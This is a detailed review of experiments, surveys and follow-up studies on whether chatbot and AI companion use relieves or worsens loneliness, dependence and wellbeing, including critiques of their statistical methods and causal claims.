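Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of nine ways for 28 days. Seven of the 11 researchers were at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. Each group used one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and had one of three types of conversation (about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked).

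Each combination of mode and conversation type had about 109 people, so each mode and each type had about 327. Phang and colleagues report that participants had 31,857 conversations, or slightly more than one per person per day.

The trial had four outcome measures:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | Eight items from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, each scored from 1 to 4 |
| Socialising | The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, on contact with and support from family and friends |
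| Emotional dependence | The five-item scale on which Graham, the programmer, scored 12 out of 25 |
| Problematic use | The 11 PCUS items, with five possible answers |

The socialising measure counts the relatives and friends a person hears from, confides in and could call on for help. It would detect a loss of friends, but probably not a few evenings spent at home with a chatbot.

On average, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month than at the start. Everyone used ChatGPT, with no comparison group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to either change. People who join a study in a bad week often feel better a month later anyway, and a change of season or the end of a university term could affect how much they see their friends.

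The comparisons between groups are more reliable because participants were assigned at random. People who used the voice modes ended up somewhat less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who used text, the opposite of what we would expect if a humanlike voice increased dependence. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. If confiding in a chatbot were the main cause of dependence, they should have been the most dependent. Perhaps they were lonelier because a daily prompt to talk about their lives reminded some of them of what was missing, though the trial did not test this.

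These differences were small, and the trial was large enough to detect most larger ones. With 327 people per mode and a correlation of 0.8 between first and last scores, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. A month of light use therefore seems to affect people in much the same way whether they type or talk, and whatever they talk about. The trial did not compare using ChatGPT with not using it, so the calculation doesn't apply to that difference.

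### The link with longer daily use

The trial's best-known result is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent, with more problematic use and less socialising. The article *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* led with this finding. It also reported that Fang and her co-authors were wary of people concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences.

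The link between longer use and loneliness calls for caution because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. Longer use may have made them lonelier, but lonelier people may also have used it for longer, and a break-up in the second week could have caused both. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. These amounts are small for a debate about heavy use, given that Ruth, who has no problem, talks to her chatbot for two hours a night.

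Fang and colleagues took account of how lonely people were at the start. Their model has roughly this form:

final loneliness = a + b × initial loneliness + c × daily minutes

It might seem better to model each person's change in loneliness instead of their final score. But subtracting initial loneliness from both sides gives:

change in loneliness = a + (b − 1) × initial loneliness + c × daily minutes

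The coefficient for daily minutes, c, is the same in both versions. Someone who was very lonely, used ChatGPT a lot and improved would lower it.

The adjustment still leaves a problem, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. Suppose nobody's true loneliness changes during the month, and true loneliness correlates at 0.3 with daily use because lonely people like talking to the chatbot. Suppose also that random error in people's answers limits the correlation between first and last scores to 0.8. The correlation between use and either score is then 0.3 × √0.8, or about 0.27, and the standardised coefficient for use is:

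(0.27 − 0.8 × 0.27) / (1 − 0.27²) ≈ 0.06

People who used the chatbot more can appear to have ended up lonelier than their first scores predicted, even if the chatbot had no effect on them. An effect of 0.06 is hard to ignore because the trial's other effects were also small. Its strongest result on how the type of conversation changed the association with daily use had a coefficient of 0.05.

Those combined results need the same caution. Fang and colleagues found that the advantages of voice faded among people who used ChatGPT the most, especially those with the neutral voice. Participants were randomly assigned a voice but chose how long to use it. If lonely people kept talking to the engaging voice but got bored with the neutral one, the heavy users in the two groups would have differed from the outset. The same trial's classifier results linking total time with emotional engagement also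 have this weakness.

Researchers could test the effect of heavier use more directly by sending a random half of participants daily reminders to use a chatbot. Suppose the reminders raised use by ten minutes a day and loneliness by 0.03 standard deviations. Each extra daily minute would then have raised loneliness by 0.003 standard deviations, provided that the reminders affected loneliness only through use. For people who already use a chatbot heavily, it would be more ethical to ask a random half to stop for a month. This would also be more useful to Colin, who wants to know whether his sleep and friendships would recover if he managed to quit.

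### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play after the games stop being fun. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of this pattern in two trials with 3,534 British adults in total, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

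In the main trial, 2,028 people, chosen to match the census, had a five- to ten-minute conversation with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues varied how much the chatbot engaged in relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming life experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they found a direction in those numbers, called a steering vector, that corresponds to this behaviour. Adding or subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model was writing made it warmer or colder by a set amount. A written instruction would have been easier, but a participant's messages can lead a model to stop following one.

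They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, with multipliers from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). In a preliminary test, 297 people found that relationship-seeking increased steadily with the multiplier, as intended, with little loss of coherence. They also randomly assigned participants in the trial to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

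The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. All the ratings are on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with it | +2.7 |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

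Participants enjoyed the warm versions more, but the gap in how engaging they found the two kinds shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Participants also felt less understood over time, by about 1.7 points a week across all versions and faster with the warm ones. Yet their sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, and more steeply with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that how much people wanted to use the chatbot had begun to diverge from how much they liked it.

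The evidence about liking is strong, because it comes from more than 37,000 ratings. Sadness is a less convincing measure of wanting. Most of its increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something without having craved it more each day. The wish for future companionship is closer to what "wanting" means. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation each, and a month later the warm versions had made no significant difference to that wish. If warmth makes people want more AI companionship, it seems to require repeated conversations.

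The researchers also tried a measure that did not rely on self-report. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They reported much more sadness than those who did not (an average of 65.6, compared with 35.9), which suggests that the sadness ratings reflected something real. But overall, the warm versions did not lead to significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because a surprising number of participants said goodbye to the coldest version.

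Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and their wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of people, wanting had risen while liking had fallen, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation. But if the two trends were random and unrelated, with each as likely to rise as to fall, a quarter of people would land in this group by chance, so the 23% does not measure how common dependency formation is.

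The difference between the groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, an increase of about four percentage points. When the researchers combined warmth with emotional conversation, which is closer to how people use companion chatbots, one more in every 11 showed it, an increase of about nine points. These people showed a possible early sign of emotional dependence, but nobody knows how many would have gone on to develop it. They had not lost control of their chatbot use, since the study set the times of their conversations.

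Warmth did not improve or damage people's wellbeing. Emotional health, a score combining depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). An effect at the upper end of that range would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to leave little room for an effect, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

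The topic of conversation did matter slightly. After a month, people who discussed their feelings had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. To check whether emotional conversations had caused harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had had only one conversation. The emotional group's emotional health was no different, while the politics group's was 0.09 standard deviations higher. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may do no direct harm but take time that people could have spent on something better. This comparison is the weakest part of the study because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the trials. The confidence interval for the politics group, 0.08 to 0.25, is also not centred on 0.09, so one of those numbers is probably wrong.

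In a five-week trial, Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged one group to use commercial chatbots for social and emotional conversations while another carried on as usual. Attachment to the chatbots rose but dependence did not. Helen could likewise become fond of her chatbot and still be able to do without it. Measuring only attachment would have made the trial's results look more worrying than they were.

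### Experiments that found relief

The best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from experiments that De Freitas and colleagues published in 2024. They compared talking to an AI companion with watching YouTube, journaling, talking to an assistant designed for tasks, and doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness more than any of these, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Because it outperformed YouTube and journaling, the companion evidently did more than provide a pleasant distraction, which might by itself make people feel better for a while.

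The researchers concluded that the main reason was feeling heard, the sense that someone has listened with attention and understanding. This mattered more than the chatbot's conversational skill. It may also explain why the assistant did less, since a competent answer about train times does not make people feel heard.

In another experiment, people used a companion every day for a week. Loneliness fell after the daily conversations, but the benefits did not build up from one day to the next. Suppose Helen's loneliness is 60 out of 100 when she gets home, 50 after she talks to her chatbot, and 60 again the following evening. A researcher who measured it before and after each conversation would record a ten-point fall every night. One who measured it only when she got home on the first and last days of the month would record no change. Both results would be correct, because Helen felt less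 lonely after each conversation but the relief did not last until the next evening.

De Freitas also reviews a six-week trial of a wellness companion among college students, which found longer-lasting benefits. Students with the app were less lonely and had better emotional and general wellbeing than students without it. The comparison group received nothing, so the trial can help a university decide whether to offer the app, but it is less informative about why the app worked. Students may have felt better partly because they expected the app to help, and keeping a daily mood diary might have helped them as much as the AI did.

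People who are already very lonely may benefit more. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes an experiment in which Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students to use Replika or to a control group, and the Replika users reported relief. The experiment needed a control group because people chosen for high loneliness scores would probably have scored lower the next time even without Replika.

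### A chatbot against a stranger or a word game

A trial at the University of British Columbia produced a much less favourable result. The researchers assigned first-year students to one of three daily activities on Discord, a messaging app. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, kept a journal, or chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had built for the trial. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). This surprised the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, whose team had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend.

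De Freitas raises two objections. The human pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, which may have given them a head start, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The second objection is less serious. Kirk and colleagues found that participants clearly noticed a chatbot's memory, but that it had no effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their wellbeing. Forgetfulness alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Sam had so little effect.

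A fellow student can also introduce her texting partner to friends or keep them company at lunch, which no chatbot can do. If that is why the texting worked, the trial shows the value of gaining a possible friend on campus more than the value of human conversation itself. Such a pairing would be harder to arrange for Helen, who has no class of newcomers to be matched with and whose alternative to the chatbot is usually an evening alone.

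In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games, which had no social content. Overall, Replika neither helped nor harmed people's social health or their relationships with others. Replika users who came to see the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people.

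That last finding comes from a randomised trial but is not itself a randomised comparison, because nobody assigned participants to see Replika as humanlike. Someone who longs for company may be quicker both to see a mind in a chatbot and to notice changes in her friendships. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to randomly vary how humanlike the chatbot is, as Kirk and colleagues did. With 183 people in two groups, the Replika trial could also have missed a small effect. Even if first and last scores correlated at 0.8, the difference between groups would have had to be at least about 0.25 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

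### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in so many ways that their results conflict less than they seem to:

| Experiment | Use | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days, about 5 minutes a day | Other modes and topics | Small differences in loneliness and dependence |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Colder versions, other topics | More attachment, no gain in wellbeing |
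| De Freitas and colleagues | Single conversations, and daily for a week | YouTube, journaling, an assistant, a stranger | Brief relief from loneliness |
| Wellness companion | 6 weeks | No app | Better wellbeing, less loneliness |
| University of British Columbia | Daily texting | Another student, journaling | No better than journaling, worse than another student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days, 10 minutes a day | Word games | No overall social effect |

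Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measured the outcome. The strongest evidence of relief comes from measurements taken straight after a conversation, and most of the null results come from measurements taken after several weeks. Kirk and colleagues found both results in the same people. Immediately after a conversation, people who used warm versions of a chatbot rated their mood about 2.5 points out of 100 higher than those who used cold versions. This difference shrank over the month, and the study found no lasting effect on emotional health.

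Brief relief is worth having, whether it comes from a chatbot, a hot bath or a good film. But it is also what Griffiths calls mood modification, one of his six components of addiction, and it gives people a reason to come back. A 20-minute experiment cannot show whether the relief will remain a small pleasure, as it has for Ruth, or whether a person will come to depend on it.

The choice of comparison matters almost as much, because a chatbot's measured benefit depends on what the comparison group does instead. If a chatbot helps more than nothing, about as much as a journal and less than a new acquaintance, three trials using those comparisons would get different but consistent results. Existing findings do conflict on two comparisons. De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling and about as much as a human stranger, whereas in the British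 Columbia trial the chatbot did no better than journaling and worse than a fellow student. The first results are about loneliness after a conversation and the second are about loneliness over time, so timing may explain both conflicts. A single trial that took both measurements could easily check this.

More warmth in a chatbot does not always mean more attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at a multiplier of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. Researchers who compared only 0 with +0.5 would conclude that warmth increases attachment, while those who compared only +0.5 with +1 would conclude that it reduces attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would score about +0.28 on this scale, not far below the peak. People might therefore become less attached to a companion designed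 to be as affectionate as possible than to a moderately friendly assistant, at least among members of the public who were not seeking affection.

A chatbot's effect also depends on what people believe about it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that AI created more closeness than humans did only when participants thought they were talking to a person. The same words may comfort people less when they know a program wrote them. Honest labelling could therefore reduce any chatbot's benefit, and by different amounts in different groups, because some people mind talking to a program much more than others do.

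The participants also differed. Lu and Guo chose severely lonely students, whereas Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, many of whom had little loneliness to relieve. In the year before the British trial, a third of its participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 4% did so daily. We can therefore learn very little from an average across all 2,028 people about the 80 or so who already resembled Helen.

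People who already use AI companions may respond to a new chatbot differently from beginners. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people with AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week on, their impressions of it grew closer to their impressions of their own companions. The study had no comparison group of people without companions, so some of this change may occur in anyone who gets used to a chatbot. But if people bring their habits of attachment with them, experienced companion users could become attached to an unfamiliar chatbot within a month when first-time users would not.

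Finally, the longest of these trials lasted only six weeks, while Helen has been talking to her chatbot for months. If the software developer had enrolled in a four-week trial when she first turned to a chatbot, the trial would probably have recorded her as a success.

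## Following users over time: whether heavy use is a cause or a symptom

Surveys and follow-up studies can cover a year of chatbot use, which a six-week trial cannot, and they include people who use chatbots far more than any trial would ask them to. But these people chose how much to use them. When heavy users are more distressed than light users, the chatbot may have distressed them, their distress may have led them to the chatbot, or something else may have caused both.

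Both explanations can also be true at once. Low mood could lead Colin to talk to his companion chatbot late at night, making him lose sleep and feel even lower. Giving up the chatbot should help him if his use is the cause, but if it is only a symptom, he would lose a comfort and still feel low.

### What a single survey can show

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, published in JAMA Network Open in 2026, surveyed 20,847 people. Of these, 10.3% used generative AI every day, and daily use was associated with 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The association was stronger among younger users.

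It is tempting to read this as the effect of AI on mood, but the same figure describes the effect of mood on AI use equally well. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people gave these results:

| | At least moderate depression | Mild or no depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 245 | 755 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |

The odds of depression are 245/755 (0.325) for daily users and 1,800/7,200 (0.25) for everyone else, a ratio of 1.3. The odds of being a daily user are 245/1,800 (0.136) for depressed people and 755/7,200 (0.105) for the rest, also a ratio of 1.3. A larger survey would estimate the ratio more precisely, but it would not help determine whether heavy use is a cause or a symptom of depression.

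Researchers can adjust only for the other causes they measured. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were both more anxious and more dependent on AI. Researchers who didn't measure abuse might attribute anxiety to AI when it came from abuse at home.

The results also depend on how use is measured. *Beyond Frequency* found almost no link between how often Chinese university students used generative AI and their depressive symptoms (a coefficient of −0.016). Students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing help, programming or company had slightly more. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* found that medical students' scores for AI dependence correlated at 0.32 with depression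 and 0.34 with anxiety. Dependence may well be more closely linked to distress than frequency is, but some dependence questionnaires include items about feeling anxious, which could inflate such correlations.

Headlines often imply a causal direction, as in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The study found that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. "Worsen" implies that the chatbot use came first, but people who are unhappy and have few friends also have more reason to seek support from a chatbot.

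### Which came first

Surveying the same people twice can at least show what came first. Huang and colleagues surveyed 5,057 Chinese adolescents about their mental health and their dependence on AI, then 3,843 in a second survey the next semester. They used a cross-lagged analysis, which fits two equations of roughly this form:

later dependence = a + b × earlier dependence + c × earlier distress

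later distress = d + e × earlier distress + f × earlier dependence

If c is positive, then among students who were equally dependent at the start, the more distressed ones became more dependent. If f is positive, then among equally distressed students, the more dependent ones became more distressed. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This supports the view that dependence is a symptom of poor mental health.

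The result is less decisive than it looks, because this kind of analysis can favour whichever questionnaire is more consistent. Suppose nobody's true distress or dependence changes, and the two correlate at 0.4. If people repeat the distress questionnaire, their scores correlate at 0.9, but for the dependence questionnaire the figure is only 0.6. The observed correlation between distress and dependence would then be 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.29, and the analysis would give:

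c = (0.29 − 0.6 × 0.29) / (1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.13

f = (0.29 − 0.9 × 0.29) / (1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.03

Distress would appear to have four times as much influence as dependence, even though neither had changed the other. The survey also covered AI in general, so it is weak evidence about companion chatbots.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) studied social use of chatbots by surveying more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict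 a loss of connection.

Both results could be right, because a person can feel lonely for a while without lacking friends. Helen might feel more isolated after a month of long conversations with her chatbot and still have the same people to call on. The result from the single question may also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn conclude that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make them lonelier, but they urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Such a loop would not be unusual. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* notes that smartphone addiction and depressive symptoms have each predicted the other in studies that surveyed people several times.

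Not every follow-up study of dependence links it to distress. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times and found that the more dependent students were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which was in turn associated with less anxiety. The researchers warn against concluding that dependence protects people. Their scale covered competitive pressure and feeling insecure without AI, and students who score high on it may simply be using AI to work hard on tasks that others put off.

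### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used the companion chatbot Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Both surveys included six questions on aspects of wellbeing such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others. Both also measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for company and how freely they confided in them.

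People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to be intensive users a year later. Intensive users at the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing than their earlier answers predicted. Through these two links, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would end the year with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower (0.42 × −0.08), enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later.

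Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that chatbots displace human company. In the second survey, intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. They write in the abstract that reduced contact "mainly" explains the link between sustained use and lower wellbeing, but the coefficients suggest a smaller share. The path through contact is 0.17 × 0.14, or about 0.024, and a link of 0.06 remains, so contact accounts for about 29% of the total (0.024 / 0.084). The remaining link, though larger, was no longer statistically significant.

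The study also cannot show that the chatbot use came before the loss of contact. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and wellbeing. If Colin had become depressed halfway through the year, he might have stopped seeing friends, talked to his chatbot more and reported lower wellbeing. His answers would fit the displacement theory even though the depression came first. Zhang and colleagues had the data to test whether people with low wellbeing at the start went on to use chatbots more, but they did not include that path in their models.

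They tried to check the timing by simulating each person's use at moments between the surveys, as a weighted mix of the two measurements with some random error. The link with wellbeing stayed negative throughout but weakened as the first survey was given more weight, as we would expect if use and wellbeing mainly vary together at the same time. In any case, a mix of two existing answers cannot show what happened between the surveys.

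Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not know how the missing people had fared. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but comparing these averages directly would be misleading because the first includes hundreds of people who never returned and who tended to be happier.

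### Motives and problematic use a year later

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked whether people's reasons for using AI predicted later problems. In August 2025, they sent a new survey to participants in the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, and 114 of the original 149 responded. A year earlier, the respondents had rated four kinds of motive: escaping stress or responsibility, relieving loneliness, entertainment, and practical goals such as learning.

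All four motives predicted higher scores for problematic use a year later. People whose overall motivation was one standard deviation above average scored 0.37 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers put the four motives into one model, none stood out, so the strength of people's motivation seemed to matter more than its type.

The researchers then looked for a mediator, an intermediate step that might connect the motive with the problem. They compared two candidates, how often people used AI and whether they used it for emotional purposes. They measured emotional purposes with two items, "to overcome certain difficulties" and "to manage my feelings". Emotional purposes accounted for 60% of the link between overall motivation and the problem, and frequency accounted for 18%. For practical motives, the figures were 94% and 39%, which can add up to more than 100% because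 each comes from a separate model. Suh and colleagues suggest that even people who start with practical goals are at risk if their use shifts to emotional purposes.

This drift is a hypothesis. The researchers measured purposes only in 2025, in the same survey as problematic use, so they did not observe anyone's purposes changing. Someone might start using a chatbot to manage her feelings and then lose control of her use, or she might lose control first and then use the chatbot to cope with the consequences. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish which came first.

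The mediator and the outcome also overlap somewhat. The researchers measured problematic use with an adapted version of the PCUS, which includes turning to AI "to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety". Anyone who agrees with that item will probably also agree that they use AI to manage their feelings. But when the researchers removed the item, the indirect effects hardly changed, from 0.24–0.37 to 0.22–0.35, so the overlap explains very little of the result.

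The comparison with frequency is less fair. The researchers recorded how often people used their most-used platform, with "several times a day" as the highest answer. Colin would get the same score as someone who asks two quick questions a day about the weather. A measure of hours might have explained more, so the study's evidence that purpose matters is stronger than its evidence that the amount of use does not.

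It is also a stretch to say that the study predicted problematic use, because participants reported so little of it. The average score was 1.62, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of 3. Nobody averaged 4, which would mean agreeing somewhat with the items. The scores mostly separate people who strongly deny having a problem from people who deny it less firmly. The researchers also left out two PCUS items because a separate dependence scale in the survey measured similar things. One was about distress without access, and the other was about failed attempts to cut down, which are one of the clearest signs that someone has lost control.

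The study did not measure problematic use earlier, so some people may already have had the same scores in 2024. Their motives might then have been part of an existing problem instead of an early warning. People did complete a separate dependence scale each time, scored from 5 to 20, and the average rose from 6.01 before the trial to 6.87 at the follow-up.

Older people scored higher for problematic use (a correlation of 0.31), whereas research on problematic technology use usually finds higher scores among the young. The sample included only three people under 26 and four over 65, so the comparison is mostly between people in their late twenties or thirties and people in middle age. Those who dropped out were younger and more likely to have a mental health condition. If the young people with the most trouble were the least likely to return, older people could appear worse off. However, dropouts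 had been no more dependent on AI than those who stayed, so dropout may not explain the age difference.

The study also provides a little randomised evidence. A year after the original trial, problematic use averaged 1.68 among people the researchers had encouraged to use AI socially and 1.52 among the others, not a significant difference. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.54 standard deviations. Five weeks of encouragement probably had no large lasting effect, but it could have had a small one.

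The follow-up studies did not all test the same direction:

| Study | Did earlier distress predict later use? | Did earlier use predict later distress? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, it predicted AI dependence | No |
| Folk and Dunn | Yes, for low social connection | Yes for one question on isolation, no for social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | No direct link |
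| Suh and colleagues | No, for loneliness and problematic use | Not tested |

The evidence that distress leads to chatbot use is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the reverse, but it isn't consistent. Suh and colleagues found that loneliness at the start of their study had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (0.03), while loneliness at follow-up correlated with it at 0.29. Perhaps loneliness and problematic use rise and fall together over weeks, too quickly for surveys a year apart to show which comes first.

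### When a company takes a companion away

Companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot without asking its users. These changes are useful evidence because a user's low mood cannot have caused them. If distress rises immediately afterwards, the change is a plausible cause.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 such events from February 2023 to May 2026. Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning, for example, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. In other cases, the chatbot's personality changed. After Character.AI introduced a new underlying model, users complained that their characters had become repetitive and no longer behaved like themselves.

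For 19 of the events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments in Reddit communities about the platforms, from 90 days before each event to two weeks after it. They used classifiers to estimate what share of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure the emotional tone of language about grief. To account for other news and general trends, they compared these communities with Reddit forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

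After a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, though the 95% interval for suicidal thoughts included no change. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, 2.2% would afterwards, which is a small change on average but potentially a serious one for the people who wrote those posts.

The reaction was stronger when the company removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship. After these events, the odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more than after other events, and the odds of loneliness about 35% more. The service was often still running. For example, people could still talk to Replika after it removed erotic roleplay, and ChatGPT users still had GPT-5.

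The reaction also seemed to fade. Stress rose by 0.056 on the model's log-odds scale and then fell by about 0.0038 a day, so almost none of the increase would be left after 14 days. The daily decline is uncertain, however. Distressed users may also have left the forum, which would make the community look calmer even if nobody had recovered.

Do and colleagues probably overestimate the effect of an average change, because they included most events only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly. The classifiers could also have mislabeled some angry posts as personal despair. They are based on words and short phrases, so a user who wrote that an update had "killed" her companion might trigger one without being in any danger.

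### Withdrawal, attachment or ordinary loss

Distress alone cannot show whether these users were going through withdrawal, separation distress or the ordinary unhappiness of losing something enjoyable or useful. But each explanation implies that something different would help.

If Colin had withdrawal symptoms when his service went down, another chatbot that provided the same excitement or escape should have relieved them. If he was attached to a particular companion, a different chatbot with the same abilities would not have comforted him much. If he had lost only a pleasant way to spend the evening, a good film might have been enough.

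Some of the reported behaviour fits attachment best. When the companion app Soulmate closed, a researcher collected accounts from 58 users, most of whom found the closure emotionally complex. Many described it as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate the same companion on another platform. A new companion was not enough for them. The distress over losing GPT-4o also suggests attachment, since its users could still chat with GPT-5 as much as they liked.

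This does not rule out withdrawal. A coffee drinker who switches to decaf can get a headache even though they are still drinking coffee. Similarly, GPT-5 or a restricted Replika may no longer have provided what users had come to crave. To separate craving from attachment, researchers would need to offer users a close substitute and see whether it relieved them.

Ordinary loss must also explain part of the reaction. Do and colleagues cite an analysis of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which found that people objected for both practical and emotional reasons, and that many cared about having a choice. A writer who has spent months learning to get good drafts out of GPT-4o has lost something valuable even if she never confided in it. Someone who paid for a year of Replika may be angry mainly because the company changed what he had bought.

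When a change disrupted the relationship, language about grief became more intense but also more positive in tone, another finding that is hard to explain by withdrawal alone. People posting fond memories and farewells might write this way, whereas withdrawal is usually just unpleasant. But the measure scores individual words, so it can't show what people meant.

Practical help may also have mattered. The odds of posts expressing loneliness rose about 49% more when the company gave users no help with the transition. That help could include saved conversations, which would matter more to someone who had lost a companion than to someone who craved the next session. But it could also include continued access to the old version, which would relieve craving too. The researchers did not separate the two kinds of help.

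Even clear evidence of withdrawal or grief would not show that using the chatbot had been harmful, because people also grieve for friends and pets that made their lives better. Two weeks of public posts can't show whether the chatbot had been doing harm. Researchers would need to follow the same users for months after the separation and check whether they slept better or saw more of their friends.

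### Different users behind the same average

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed data from 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes. About three-quarters of them mainly used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. The researchers applied latent profile analysis to group people by five measures: how useful they found the AI, how enriching the exchange felt, how much they felt in tune with it, whether they thought it could have feelings, and how much it had become part of their sense of self.

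They chose five profiles, listed here from least to most involved with the AI:

| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness (1–7) | Closeness and care (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |

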